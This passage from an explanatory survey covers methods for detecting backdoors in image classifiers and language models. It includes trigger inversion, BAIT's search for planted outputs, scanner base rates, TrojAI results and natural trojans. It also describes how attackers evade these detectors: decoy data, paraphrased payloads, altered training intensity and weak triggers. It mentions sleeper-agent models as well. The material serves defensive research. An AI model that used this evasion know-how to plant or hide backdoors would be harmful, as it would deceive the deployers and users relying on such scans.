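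Many models have no available base model to compare with. A developer who trains a model from scratch has no earlier version to publish, and others keep theirs private or don't say which model they started from. Comparing with another model of the same architecture doesn't help, because independent training runs put neurons in different orders and the difference between the two models is mostly noise. The deployer must then use methods that examine only the model's own weights. For a small classifier, these can be the Q-test or a detector trained on sorted weights. Such methods would require training many more models of the same size as references for a large language model trained from scratch.

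## Searching for the trigger itself

Trigger inversion aims to recover the trigger itself, which weight analysis rarely does. It keeps the model fixed and uses optimisation to search for an input pattern that causes the planted behaviour. A deployer can then add the pattern to ordinary inputs and observe the behaviour.

For almost any neural network, backdoored or not, an optimiser can find a pattern that fools it. So the deployer needs a way to tell a planted trigger from an ordinary weakness.

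### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proposes using size to tell a backdoor trigger from other changes that force a network to choose a given class. Making a network classify every traffic sign as "speed limit" normally takes a large change to the picture, because the change has to override whatever sign is there. In a network with the yellow-square backdoor from *BadNets*, a change the size of the square is enough. The smallest change that sends all inputs to the attacker's class can't be larger than the trigger, and it should be much smaller than the change any other class requires.

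The method treats each class in turn as the possible target. For class *t*, it searches for a pattern *Δ*, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask *m*, which gives a number between 0 and 1 for how far the pattern replaces the original pixel. Pixel *i* of a picture *x* becomes

*x′ᵢ* = (1 − *mᵢ*) *xᵢ* + *mᵢ* *Δᵢ*

The search then adjusts *m* and *Δ* to minimise, over a set of clean pictures,

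loss( *f*(*x′*), *t* ) + *λ* Σ *mᵢ*

The first term falls as the model *f* assigns more of the altered pictures to class *t*. The second term is the size of the mask, roughly the number of pixels it covers, multiplied by a weight *λ*. Wang and colleagues adjust *λ* during the search so that *f* still assigns more than 99% of the altered pictures to class *t*.

This gives one mask size per class, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. To decide whether any of them is abnormally small, the method uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median:

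index(*t*) = |*sₜ* − median| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. Unlike a standard deviation, the MAD hardly changes when one value is extreme. The method flags a class if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

Suppose a classifier has seven classes with mask sizes of 15, 58, 61, 65, 68, 72 and 80. The median is 65. The distances from it are 50, 7, 4, 0, 3, 7 and 15, and their median is 7, which the constant scales to 10.4. The first class has an index of 50 ÷ 10.4 = 4.8, so it is probably the attacker's target. The last class has an index of 1.4 and a mask larger than the median, so it is not suspect. The code page for *Neural Cleanse* gives a real case with 43 classes of traffic signs, where the median was 64.5, the scaled MAD was 13.2, and one class had a mask size of 16.1, for an index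 of 3.65.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks that recognise digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, while the clean versions were all below 2. The method was less precise at identifying the class the attacker had chosen. In a network that recognises 1,283 people, it flagged the right person along with 23 others.

### What a recovered trigger is good for

In the traffic-sign network, the attacker's trigger was a white square of 16 pixels. The recovered mask had a size of 14.7 and lay in the same place. The match was much worse in two face recognisers that another team had backdoored by tuning the trigger to particular neurons. In one of them, the real trigger had a size of 3,481, while the recovered one had a size of only 311 and lay in a different part of the picture. That network had learned to respond to a wider range of patterns than the attacker's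 trigger, and the search found the smallest of them.

Even an approximate trigger helps repair a backdoored network. Wang and colleagues took a small set of clean pictures, pasted the recovered trigger on a fifth of them, kept the correct labels, and retrained each network for one pass. The attack success rate of the real trigger fell from at least 97% to at most 6.7%. Retraining on clean pictures alone left it above 93% in the four networks with BadNets-style backdoors.

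A recovered trigger that poorly matches the attacker's can mislead a deployer who uses it to check a repair. In one of the two face recognisers, the researchers pruned the 30% of neurons in one layer that responded most strongly to the recovered trigger. The recovered trigger then worked only 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

### How attackers defeat the size test

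Wang and colleagues also looked for attacks that their method would miss. The simplest is to use a larger trigger. On 32-by-32-pixel images of traffic signs, a square trigger larger than 14 by 14 no longer stood out from the masks of clean classes. An attacker can also plant triggers for many classes at once, which makes a small mask look normal. With more than 8 of the 43 classes affected, the outlier test became unreliable. The search still recovered the triggers, though, and a person looking at them might have noticed the attack.

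A backdoor that affects only one kind of input is harder to search for. If the trigger works only on stop signs, no small mask will make the model classify every picture as "speed limit". The deployer has to search each pair of original and target class separately, so 43 classes require 1,806 searches instead of 43. Wang and colleagues found such a backdoor in a digit recogniser this way but did not test the idea further.

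Reese and colleagues describe K-Arm, a method from the TrojAI programme that makes large searches more manageable. It works on one candidate class at a time and favours those whose masks are small or shrinking quickly, with some randomness so that the real target isn't dropped too early. The randomness matters because the real target's mask can be large at first. In one TrojAI model, it was still larger than many others in the fifth round of optimisation.

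Neural Cleanse did much worse when other people chose the attacks. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports on the 2022 contest whose models Huster and colleagues used to test sorted weights. The organisers made the backdoors hard to find by fine-tuning clean networks and penalising large departures from the originals. They also trained each network to react only to the exact trigger. Neural Cleanse scored a ROC-AUC of 0.74 on these networks, and 0.60 in a final round that used an even more evasive attack. The winning teams scored almost 1.00 in both rounds, but the organisers had given them labelled clean and backdoored networks to learn from.

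Finding the trigger was harder than detecting the backdoor. In a separate part of the contest, the organisers told teams that every network had a backdoor and asked where in the picture the trigger was. They scored each answer by dividing the area where the predicted and true locations overlapped by the total area the two covered. Neural Cleanse scored 6.6% and the winner only 28.4%.

Training a network to react only to the exact trigger makes the trigger harder to find, because an optimiser needs partial success to guide it. The search can improve on a nearly correct square that already works half the time, but if only the exact square works, small changes don't reveal the right direction. Reese and colleagues report that, against such backdoors in object detectors, recovered triggers often worked only 50% to 70% of the time. Patches found in clean models can also work more than 50% of the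 time, so success rate alone doesn't distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. GRASP, another attack from the programme, shapes how quickly the model's output changes around triggered inputs, and it evaded gradient-based searches without weakening the backdoor.

### Searching without gradients or much data

Neural Cleanse needs gradients, which measure how a small change to each pixel would affect the output. A deployer can't compute them if the supplier ships the model as a locked program. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) presents a search designed for this situation. It assumes that the deployer can only run the model, has one copy of it and a few clean inputs, and must decide whether it has a backdoor before putting it into service.

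The deployer begins with general descriptions of possible triggers: a patch, a faint overlay, a colour filter, a warp of the whole picture. Each description defines a set of candidates. For a patch, the search does the following:

1. Start with a random patch.
2. Change it slightly at random, for instance by altering one pixel, its shape or its position.
3. Try both versions on a small batch of clean pictures. Keep the new one if it works better.
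4. If it works worse, keep it anyway with some probability, which starts near 1 and falls towards 0.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

This is simulated annealing, a standard search technique. Accepting some bad steps early stops the search from getting stuck on a patch that is merely better than its neighbours.

The attack success rate would be a poor guide in step 3. A change could raise the probability of the attacker's class from 10% to 40% on every picture without flipping any labels, because the correct class stays ahead. The success rate would remain zero, giving the search no sign of the improvement. Popovic and colleagues therefore use a smoothed version of the rate that rises with such improvements and otherwise tracks the real one closely.

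Popovic and colleagues report almost perfect detection across a wide range of attacks, models and datasets, including backdoors that affect only one original class. But the search can find only the kinds of trigger that someone has specified. It also counts any pattern with a high success rate as a backdoor, even if the weakness is accidental. They accept this because an accidental weakness is dangerous too, but it makes a detection a weak basis for accusing a supplier.

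### Why text is harder

Text consists of separate tokens, so an optimiser can't change a word slightly and see whether that helps, as it can with the brightness of a pixel. Gradients therefore don't lead directly from one candidate trigger to a better one.

Two TrojAI methods for language classifiers get around this by optimising a weighted mixture of all tokens in the vocabulary. The problem is then to turn the mixture back into a real word. DBS does this with a temperature *τ*. If *zᵢ* is the score of token *i*, its weight in the mixture is

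*wᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ* / *τ*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ* / *τ*)

If two tokens score 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27, while a temperature of 0.1 gives the first token almost all the weight. A low temperature pushes the search to pick one token, but starting at a low temperature traps the search in poor solutions. So DBS starts at a high temperature and lowers it as the search proceeds.

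The other method, PICCOLO, uses the mixture to pick out likely trigger words instead of trying to recover the whole phrase, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. Reese and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of around 0.9 for PICCOLO on 3,839 language models, about half of them backdoored. Such a search also has to ignore words with a legitimate effect, such as "magnificent", which should push a film-review classifier towards "positive".

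Both methods can try every possible target because a classifier has only a few answers, but a chatbot can answer with any text. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a planted seven-token response, "Micheal! He is the best". A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can produce 32,000⁷ sequences of that length, or about 3 × 10³¹. For each one, a deployer would have to search for a trigger that works on many different prompts and produces every token of the response in order.

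Shen and colleagues tried to find the trigger and the response together. At each stage, the search adjusted the trigger until all prompts led to the same next token, then added that token to the response. But a trigger adjusted to produce the fifth token often no longer produced the first four. In a test on a Llama 2 model, four search algorithms ended with a loss of around 4.5, while the real trigger and response had a loss of 0.1.

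### BAIT: searching for the planted output

BAIT searches for the planted response rather than the trigger. This works because a language model learns to predict each token from all the text before it. An attacker who trains a model to write a fixed sentence after a trigger also trains it to continue that sentence once it has begun. If a deployer supplies the first word, a backdoored model may complete the sentence without the trigger.

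Suppose 1% of the training responses are "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", one of the planted sentences in the study. Suppose also that 2% of the clean responses begin with "We". Among all responses that begin with "We", the share of poisoned ones is

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.34

After "We have kidnapped", the share is close to 1 because hardly any clean response begins that way, so the model has learned that "you" comes next. Shen and colleagues use Bayes' rule in the same way to prove a lower bound on the probability of each later token in the planted sentence. For a typical backdoored Llama 3 model, the bound is 0.78. The proof assumes that neither the trigger nor the planted sentence occurs in the clean data.

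The scan needs about 20 ordinary prompts and the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens:

1. Take a token from the vocabulary and add it to each prompt as the first token of the response.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts.
3. If one token clearly leads, add it. If the probabilities are spread widely, give up on this starting token. In between, try the five most likely tokens, look one step ahead, and keep the one with the most confident continuation.
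4. Continue until the response ends or reaches 20 tokens, and record the average probability of the tokens as its score.
5. Repeat for every token in the vocabulary. If the best score exceeds 0.9, treat the model as backdoored.

The look-ahead in step 3 allowed the scan to find the backdoor in the kidnapping example. With the 20 prompts, "are" had a probability of 0.26 after "We", while "have" had only 0.17. A scan that always took the most probable next word produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with a score of 0.37, and missed the backdoor. Looking one step ahead showed that "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "have", while the most probable word after "are" had only 0.17.

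Shen and colleagues compared BAIT with five other trigger-search methods on 122 open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, about half of them backdoored. BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for the other methods. Its precision and recall imply one missed backdoor and one false alarm among the 122 models. It also correctly classified 20 larger models, some with 70 billion parameters.

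The researchers also planted backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, which reveals only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT flagged all three models. It recovered two of the planted responses exactly and the third inexactly, as "Micheal's impeachment is the best!"

An attacker who knows about BAIT can break the link between the words of the planted sentence. Shen and colleagues simulated this by scattering pieces of the sentence through clean responses, so that the model learned not to continue it without the trigger. With 10% poisoned examples and 10% decoys, the attack worked 83% of the time and BAIT still detected it. With 20% of each, the attack worked 91% of the time and BAIT's score fell just below the detection threshold. But the quality of the model's ordinary answers fell by a third, and the planted sentence appeared in about one in ten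 responses to prompts without the trigger, which a buyer would probably notice.

Shen and colleagues also tried to evade detection by rewording, which has a less obvious drawback for the attacker. They planted 20 paraphrases of one message instead of a single sentence. When 10% of the examples were poisoned, the backdoor worked 49% of the time and BAIT's score was only 0.53. At 20%, the backdoor worked 91% of the time and BAIT caught it. They regard the 10% version as less harmful because it is unreliable, but an attacker who wants to spread propaganda or delete a database may be content with a backdoor that works half the time.

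### TrojAI's results by round

Reese and colleagues list the ROC-AUC of three teams in 17 rounds of TrojAI under the heading of trigger inversion:

| Round | Purdue and UMass | Indiana University | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
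| Sentiment classification, March 2021 | 0.94 | 0.95 | – |
| Sentiment classification, April 2021 | 0.94 | 0.79 | – |
| Recognising names in text, May 2021 | 0.92 | 0.83 | – |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.84 | – |
| Mixed language tasks, January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Image classification, September 2022 | – | – | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | – | – |
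| Reinforcement learning, July 2023 | – | – | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement learning, August 2023 | – | – | 1.00 |
| Android apps, November 2023 | – | – | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | – | – | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

They call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as models grew larger. The Purdue team's twelve results support this, all lying between 0.90 and 1.00 across images, text and object detection. The team also did well in the February 2023 round on object detection, where the linear weight detector had failed. The team's cross-entropy never exceeded 0.34, about half that of always answering "50%", so its probabilities were informative about individual models.

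However, some of the high scores came without searching for a trigger. In the reinforcement learning rounds, SRI measured how small changes in an agent's observations would affect its actions, and trained a classifier on known clean and backdoored agents. Weight analysis also did better than SRI's search in the September 2022 round on images. The low scores in the Indiana column show that results depend heavily on which search is used. In August 2020, the Indiana team's cross-entropy was 6.19, far worse than answering "50%" every time.

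BAIT scored a perfect 1.00 on the second of the language-model round's two versions, at its first attempt and with no further tuning. SRI matched it with a related method that measures how strongly the first part of a text predicts the rest, which is high for sequences a model has memorised. Both methods suited the round because its planted responses were fixed. The round also had only twelve test models, so a perfect ranking is weaker evidence than the same score would be on the hundreds of models in earlier rounds.

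### Scanners that read a model's memory

Memorisation can reveal the trigger as well as the response. In early 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft described a scanner for language models with backdoors like those of Anthropic's sleeper agents. They found that such models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so memory extraction, which gets a model to reproduce parts of its training data, can leak text that contains the trigger. They also found that a trigger in the input produces distinctive patterns in the model's output probabilities and its attention heads (the units of its attention mechanism), and these patterns help the scanner recognise triggers.

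The scanner requires no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It runs the model without computing gradients, so it avoids the unstable optimisation that Shen and colleagues ran into. It requires access to the attention heads, which a deployer has with downloaded weights but not through an ordinary chat interface. The approach also depends on the model having memorised something recognisable. If an attacker taught the backdoor with thousands of varied examples and repeated none of them, the model would probably leak less.

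Models that write code are difficult for BAIT because, as Ahmed and Wang (2026) point out, it looks for one sequence of tokens that the model produces consistently, while the same security hole can be written in many ways. Their scanner, CodeScan, looks for a type of vulnerability instead of a fixed string, and works without access to the weights. The deployer has to name the types of vulnerability to check for and supply prompts for tasks in which they could occur. A scan for one type would not reveal a backdoor that inserts another.

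### Triggers that fall outside the search

According to Reese and colleagues, the main assumption behind trigger inversion is that the trigger is consistent and small. A trigger that changes many pixels can still count as small if it makes a compact change in the model's internal activations. A photo filter changes every pixel, so its mask is as large as the picture and Neural Cleanse's size test does not work on it. FeatureRE, a later method, searches for the trigger in the activations instead, where a backdoor's features tend to be separate from ordinary ones. Reese and colleagues report that it classified 93% of models correctly in tests that included such whole-image triggers. Another method, UNICORN, searches for a transformation of the picture along with the mask and pattern.

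Some backdoors need a two-part trigger, such as a certain patch in the picture and a certain word in the question. Adding only one part changes nothing, so a search that varies only the picture or only the text gets no signal. TIJO, another TrojAI method, searches for both parts together, which raised the ROC-AUC from 0.6 to 0.92 on models that answer questions about pictures. BAIT avoids this problem because it doesn't search for the trigger. Most of the backdoors in its tests required one phrase in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and another in the user's message.

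The trigger can also be a meaning rather than a fixed string. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that a backdoor may respond to the topic of a prompt or to any mention of events after the model's training ended. Thousands of different sentences could set it off. A search might find one of them by chance, but the deployer would then have to work out what it has in common with the rest. A trigger that depends on context built up over several turns of a conversation is even harder to find, since these searches add a short string to a single prompt.

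BAIT can handle such triggers as long as the planted response is a fixed text, but many harmful behaviours have no fixed text. Anthropic's sleeper agents, for instance, wrote different insecure code for each task. A model that complies with harmful requests or speaks badly of one politician also words its answers differently each time. To search for the triggers for such behaviours, a deployer needs an automatic test for the behaviour, and so has to guess in advance what it is.

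Reese and colleagues report a perfect score on large language models, but those models had fixed triggers and fixed responses. They also write that subtle new triggers, such as abstract concepts and conversational context, make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models. A deployer whose scan finds nothing therefore has some evidence against a backdoor with a fixed trigger and response, but almost none against one that responds to a topic with freely worded text.

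## Why a detector's test score does not carry over to a new model

A scan that flags a model can be as hard to interpret as one that finds nothing. Researchers usually test detectors on collections in which about half the models have backdoors and one team trained all of them in similar ways. The next model a deployer downloads comes from someone else and is very probably clean. Because of these two differences, a detector's test score is not a reliable measure of how well it will work on that model.

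### From a test score to a probability

Suppose 1 in 1,000 downloadable models has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 95% of backdoored models and flags 5% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 models, 100 have backdoors, and the scanner flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models. So only 95 of the 5,090 flagged models, or about 1.9%, have a backdoor.

This is Bayes' rule. Let *p* be the share of models with a backdoor, *d* the share of backdoored models that the scanner catches, and *f* its false-positive rate. Then:

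- Pr[ backdoor, given a flag ] = *pd* ÷ ( *pd* + (1 − *p*) *f* )
- Pr[ backdoor, given a pass ] = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ ( *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) )

The table repeats the calculation for a scanner with a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

| Out of 100,000 models | 5% false-positive rate | 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored and flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Clean and flagged | 4,995 | 100 |
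| Chance that a flagged model has a backdoor | 1.9% | 49% |
| Backdoored and passed | 5 | 5 |
| Clean and passed | 94,905 | 99,800 |
| Chance that a passed model has a backdoor | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

If 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches nearly all of those but also flags 5% of clean models, only about 2% of its flags are right. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 clean models, about half are right, but that falls to 9% if only 1 model in 10,000 has a backdoor. Nobody knows the real share. Test collections can contain far more backdoored models than that. In a collection where half the models have backdoors, about 95% of the flags from the scanner with the 5% false alarm rate would be right, and its developer could truthfully report that figure.

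A clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 19,000. That figure depends heavily on the share of backdoors the scanner catches and hardly at all on its false-positive rate. If the scanner catches only half of all backdoors, the chance after a clean result is 1 in 1,900, and if it can't detect the kind of backdoor in question, a clean result changes nothing. Most of the reassurance comes from the assumption that backdoors are rare, since at 1 in 1,000, someone who approved every model without scanning it would be right 99.9% of the time.

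Current detectors are far from a 0.1% false-positive rate. In Bulut's tests, the language-model reviewer caught 85% of backdoors and raised false alarms on 2.2% of clean updates. If 1 update in 1,000 had a backdoor, just under 4% of its flags would be right. Showing that a scanner has reached 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean models without a single false alarm, because a scanner that raises none on *n* clean models could still have a true false-positive rate as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The test sets in TrojAI's first twelve rounds had between 50 and 252 clean models each.

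A false-positive rate also depends on which clean models the tester chose. Khilar, for example, got false alarms by changing the learning rate. Bulut tried to make the clean cases harder by including updates whose training answers contained suspicious ".invalid" addresses as often as a backdoored update's, but only where the task asked for one. The reviewer flagged 2 of 320 updates of one such kind and 3 of 320 of another. However, the word "invalid" appeared on only 2 of the 736 summary pages for these updates, so the reviewer seldom had the chance to mistake a requested address for a sign of a backdoor.

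How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the deployer does next. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes a method that detects backdoors and then repairs the models it flags. It wrongly flagged 12 clean models, about a quarter of those tested. Repairing them lowered their accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on average and never by more than 4.7, because the procedure rejects any repair that lowers accuracy by more than five points. Two older repair methods that removed real backdoors equally well lowered the accuracy of clean models by 20 to 31 points on average. A deployer whose repair method lowers accuracy only slightly can tolerate many false alarms, but one that would reject the model or accuse its supplier needs a much lower rate.

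### Detectors tried on another round's models

These calculations assume that the catch rate and the false-positive rate stay the same on new models. Reese and colleagues tested this assumption with detectors that teams had submitted to three TrojAI image-classification rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021). They ran the detectors from each round on the models from the other two. The task was the same in all three rounds, so this was a fairly mild test.

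Detectors that did well in their own round mostly did poorly in the others. The Purdue and Rutgers team's detectors worked well on the August models, carried over slightly to the December models, and did badly on the February models. The ARM and UC San Diego team's detectors did well on the December models but poorly in both other rounds. SRI's February detectors did well on the February models but not on the earlier ones.

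By February, the Purdue and Rutgers team had detectors that worked on that round's models, did well on the August models and did reasonably on the December ones. Reese and colleagues count this progress as a success for the programme. But the team had already worked on the August and December rounds, whereas a deployer needs a detector that works on models the detector's developers have never seen. None of the team's December detectors worked well on the February models, even though several still did well on the August ones.

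These comparisons used cross-entropy, so some detectors may have ranked the unfamiliar models well but given badly set probabilities.

The programme's holdout set could not have revealed the problem. Reese and colleagues also compared detectors' scores on the February round's training, test and holdout models. Three early submissions from the Purdue and Rutgers team did very well on the training models but poorly on the other two sets, a standard sign of overfitting. The next submission scored worse on the training models but improved enough on the other two sets to meet the round's target. In the cases the evaluators examined, test scores were not noticeably better than holdout scores, so teams had apparently not tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions. But the holdout models came from the same population as the test models, so a good holdout score shows that a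 detector has learned something general about that population, not about models that someone else trained.

Reese and colleagues report that many detectors performed well despite changes in a model's architecture or source dataset, but were extremely sensitive to its learning rate, the number of passes over the training data, and the trigger's characteristics. This is a problem for deployers because an attacker can choose all three.

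### An attacker who changes the training settings

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested how much an attacker could gain by changing only ordinary training settings. They planted backdoors in RoBERTa-base, a small language model, which they trained either to judge film reviews or to recognise hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a natural sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They trained the backdoors at three intensities:

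| Training | Share of data poisoned | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the attack success rate reached 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes over the data |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the attack success rate reached 70% |

The moderate settings resemble those that benchmarks usually use. Researchers choose them because these settings plant a working backdoor efficiently, but an attacker who trains a model once can use less efficient ones. All three kinds of training produced usable backdoors, with average attack success rates of at least 74% and clean accuracy between 91% and 95%.

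The study used two trigger searches, PICCOLO and DBS, and a weight classifier trained on layer statistics from 100 reference models. On 140 sentiment models from a TrojAI round, half of them backdoored, the three detectors caught between 69% and 81% of the backdoored models and correctly passed between 83% and 100% of the clean ones.

The tests covered 18 combinations of two tasks, three triggers and three detectors. Aggressive and conservative training each made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of them. In the worst case, the weight classifier's detection rate on the hate-speech task fell from 100% to 0%. PICCOLO caught almost none of the film-review backdoors even when the models had been trained moderately, though it had done well on TrojAI's sentiment models.

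Conservative and aggressive training defeat trigger searches for different reasons. Yan and colleagues examined the loss around a real trigger, which a search is designed to minimise. At the trigger itself, the loss was about 0.6 in the moderately trained model but about 5.0 in the conservatively trained one, so a search that landed on the exact trigger in the latter might still reject it. Aggressive training makes the model respond only to the exact trigger, like the evasive networks in the Trojan Detection Challenge, so the search has almost no gradient to follow.

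Aggressive training also defeated the weight classifier, because it changed the weights much more than moderate training did. The classifier had learned to recognize only moderately trained backdoors, and the aggressively trained models fell outside the range of its reference models. A person might have noticed that their weights were unusual.

Yan and colleagues suggest adding reference models trained at other intensities, but they did not test this. Their experiments used only one small model, and the comparison covered only backdoored models, so it doesn't show whether the false-positive rate would also have changed.

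Image detectors have a similar weakness when an attacker poisons less of the training data. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports tests on BadNets backdoors. When the poisoned share of the training data fell from 5% to 0.1%, the detection accuracy of UNICORN, a trigger search, fell from 95% to 54%, and that of another method, BTI-DBF, fell from 100% to 72%. Backdoors affecting only one or a few original classes were also consistently harder to detect than those affecting every class. The tests used only ten clean and ten backdoored models per dataset, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the falls are large.

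### Backdoors that work only some of the time

TrojAI accepted a backdoored model into a round only if its triggers worked reliably. An attacker may not need them to be that reliable. If a trigger works 30% of the time and attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. Reese and colleagues therefore went back to models that the evaluators had trained but left out of two rounds because their backdoors were too weak.

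The August 2023 round on question answering required models to score at least 0.75 on triggered questions, where the score measures how closely a model's answer matches the planted one. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. Reese and colleagues ran every detector that teams had submitted to the round by March 2024 on the rejected models and the round's clean ones. The median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05.

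The result was much worse for large language models. The April 2024 round had required each trigger to work more than 95% of the time. Among 40 models they had trained, the evaluators found 12 that performed well on ordinary tasks but whose triggers all failed to meet that requirement. Four teams' detectors had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.00 on the official test, but their scores on these 12 models varied widely, and the worst was close to chance.

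Reese and colleagues don't explain why the two rounds differed so much, but part of the reason is probably what the detectors measure. At least two of the teams with perfect scores on language models looked for a planted response that the model had memorised. A model that has learned its backdoor less thoroughly will probably continue the response with less confidence, so its score may fall below the threshold. Some of the strongest detectors for question-answering models examine the weights instead, and poisoned training changes the weights even if the backdoor is unreliable.

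The way the evaluators chose the detectors may also have widened the gap. For question answering, they used every submission, including mediocre ones whose scores had little room to fall, although they found no strong link between a detector's original score and how far it fell. For language models, they used only each team's best submission on an official test with twelve models. Selecting detectors by such a small test favours those that were partly lucky, and their scores would tend to fall on any new models.

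Twelve models is also a small sample for measuring how far the scores fell. Each backdoored model that a detector ranks below all the clean ones lowers that detector's ROC-AUC by one-twelfth, or about 0.08. A fall from 1.00 to around 0.50 requires roughly six such misses, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the experiment can't show how weak a backdoor has to be before these detectors miss it. A trigger that works 94% of the time counted as weak in this round but would have counted as strong in the question-answering round.

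### Natural trojans

A detector can also find a trigger that works although nobody planted one. Such a natural trojan arises when a model learns a shortcut from ordinary training data. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier for aerial photographs. Schools often have a football pitch nearby and military bases seldom do, so the model may come to treat a pitch as a sign of a school. Anyone who discovered this could build a pitch on a base to disguise it. (Reese and colleagues often prefer the term "natural vulnerability", because "trojan" suggests that someone intended the weakness.)

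They looked for something like this in a real classifier, which they trained on about a million satellite images of some 60 kinds of site. Its error rate for military facilities was significantly different in pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. They had tried many time windows and reported the one with the largest difference, which exaggerates the effect. Even so, the difference was about 14 standard errors, too large for the choice of window to explain easily. Time of day doesn't change what a building is, so the model must have been relying on something it shouldn't.

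To estimate how often natural trojans mislead detectors, Reese and colleagues counted the clean models that at least half of the teams had judged to be backdoored. Such models made up between 4% and 14% of the clean test models in nine of TrojAI's first twelve rounds, and the other three rounds had only one or two each. Across all twelve rounds, they made up 126 of 1,730 clean models, or 7%. These models are only candidates for natural trojans, since the teams could have misjudged them for other reasons.

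The candidates shared some features. In several rounds, they were more likely than other models to have had strong adversarial training, which exposes a model to misleading inputs to make it more robust. In one round on sentiment classification, half of the 36 candidates were trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of eleven datasets in use. Such patterns did not appear in every round, and many models with the same features did not cause false alarms. But the patterns suggest that detectors' mistakes are not independent, so a deployer who runs a second scanner on a flagged model may get the same false alarm.

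Reese and colleagues then tried to create triggers for clean models directly. They used traffic-sign classifiers from a September 2022 round and optimised a patch on each to make it misread signs. Large patches worked on almost all models, clean or backdoored. Some small patches, which covered 5% to 15% of the sign as the planted triggers did, worked more than 80% of the time on backdoored models. On the kinds of sign that a planted trigger affected, 73% of these patches produced the same wrong answer as the planted trigger, so the search had in effect rediscovered the backdoor. Once the evaluators set aside such cases, clean and backdoored models looked much alike. No remaining small patch worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time.

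In that round, planted triggers differed from natural ones in how reliably they worked. An attacker could evade a deployer's rule based on this difference by planting a backdoor that works only 40% of the time. The difference also doesn't hold for clean models in general.

### 315 triggers in 54 clean models

In 2024, *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, by Tao, Cheng and colleagues, reported a much broader search. It covered 54 clean models, 40 that classified images and 14 that processed text, from sources such as the official PyTorch website and popular GitHub pages. The researchers searched each model for triggers of the same general form as those in 20 known backdoor attacks. They found 315 triggers, with at least one in every model.

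Some triggers that nobody planted were more effective than planted ones. In VGG16, a standard image classifier, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels made the model give the wrong answer researchers had chosen for 93.8% of 50,000 test pictures. A planted trigger they used for comparison was about 48 by 48 pixels. In a model that judged film reviews, inserting the word "tomatoes" changed the verdict on 90% of the test reviews.

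The training data seems to be the main cause. Tao and colleagues trained three models, each on a random 80% of the same image dataset, and searched each one for a trigger. All the triggers were mostly blue, and each worked on the other two models between 81% and 96% of the time. An attacker could therefore find a trigger on their own model and use it on someone else's, as long as both were trained on similar data.

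Tao and colleagues' result differs from TrojAI's partly because the two groups used different methods. The TrojAI evaluators looked only for small patches on traffic signs and tried to reproduce the conditions of the original pictures, including rain and fog. Tao and colleagues allowed many more kinds of change and counted a trigger if it was no larger than those in the corresponding planted attack. One kind, which replaces half the picture with half of another, worked almost 100% of the time on 20 small image classifiers, a result they call unsurprising. Excluding this kind would lower the total, but ordinary patches also worked 88% of the time on average in those classifiers.

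Existing scanners found far fewer of the natural triggers. Neural Cleanse found 24, and two other tools found 53 and 65, all of them patches. A clean model may therefore still have a usable trigger even when a scanner finds none.

No comparable count exists for language models at the scale of a modern chatbot. Reese and colleagues explain how natural trojans could arise in these models from stereotypes, accidental correlations or overused phrases in the training text, but they found very little research on the subject. In their own experiments with deliberately backdoored Llama 2 and Gemma 2 models, the attention mechanism gave more weight to a planted trigger word in the model trained to react to it than in the clean model. This finding may later help to identify natural trojans, but it doesn't show how common they are.

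### Whether flagging a natural trojan is a mistake

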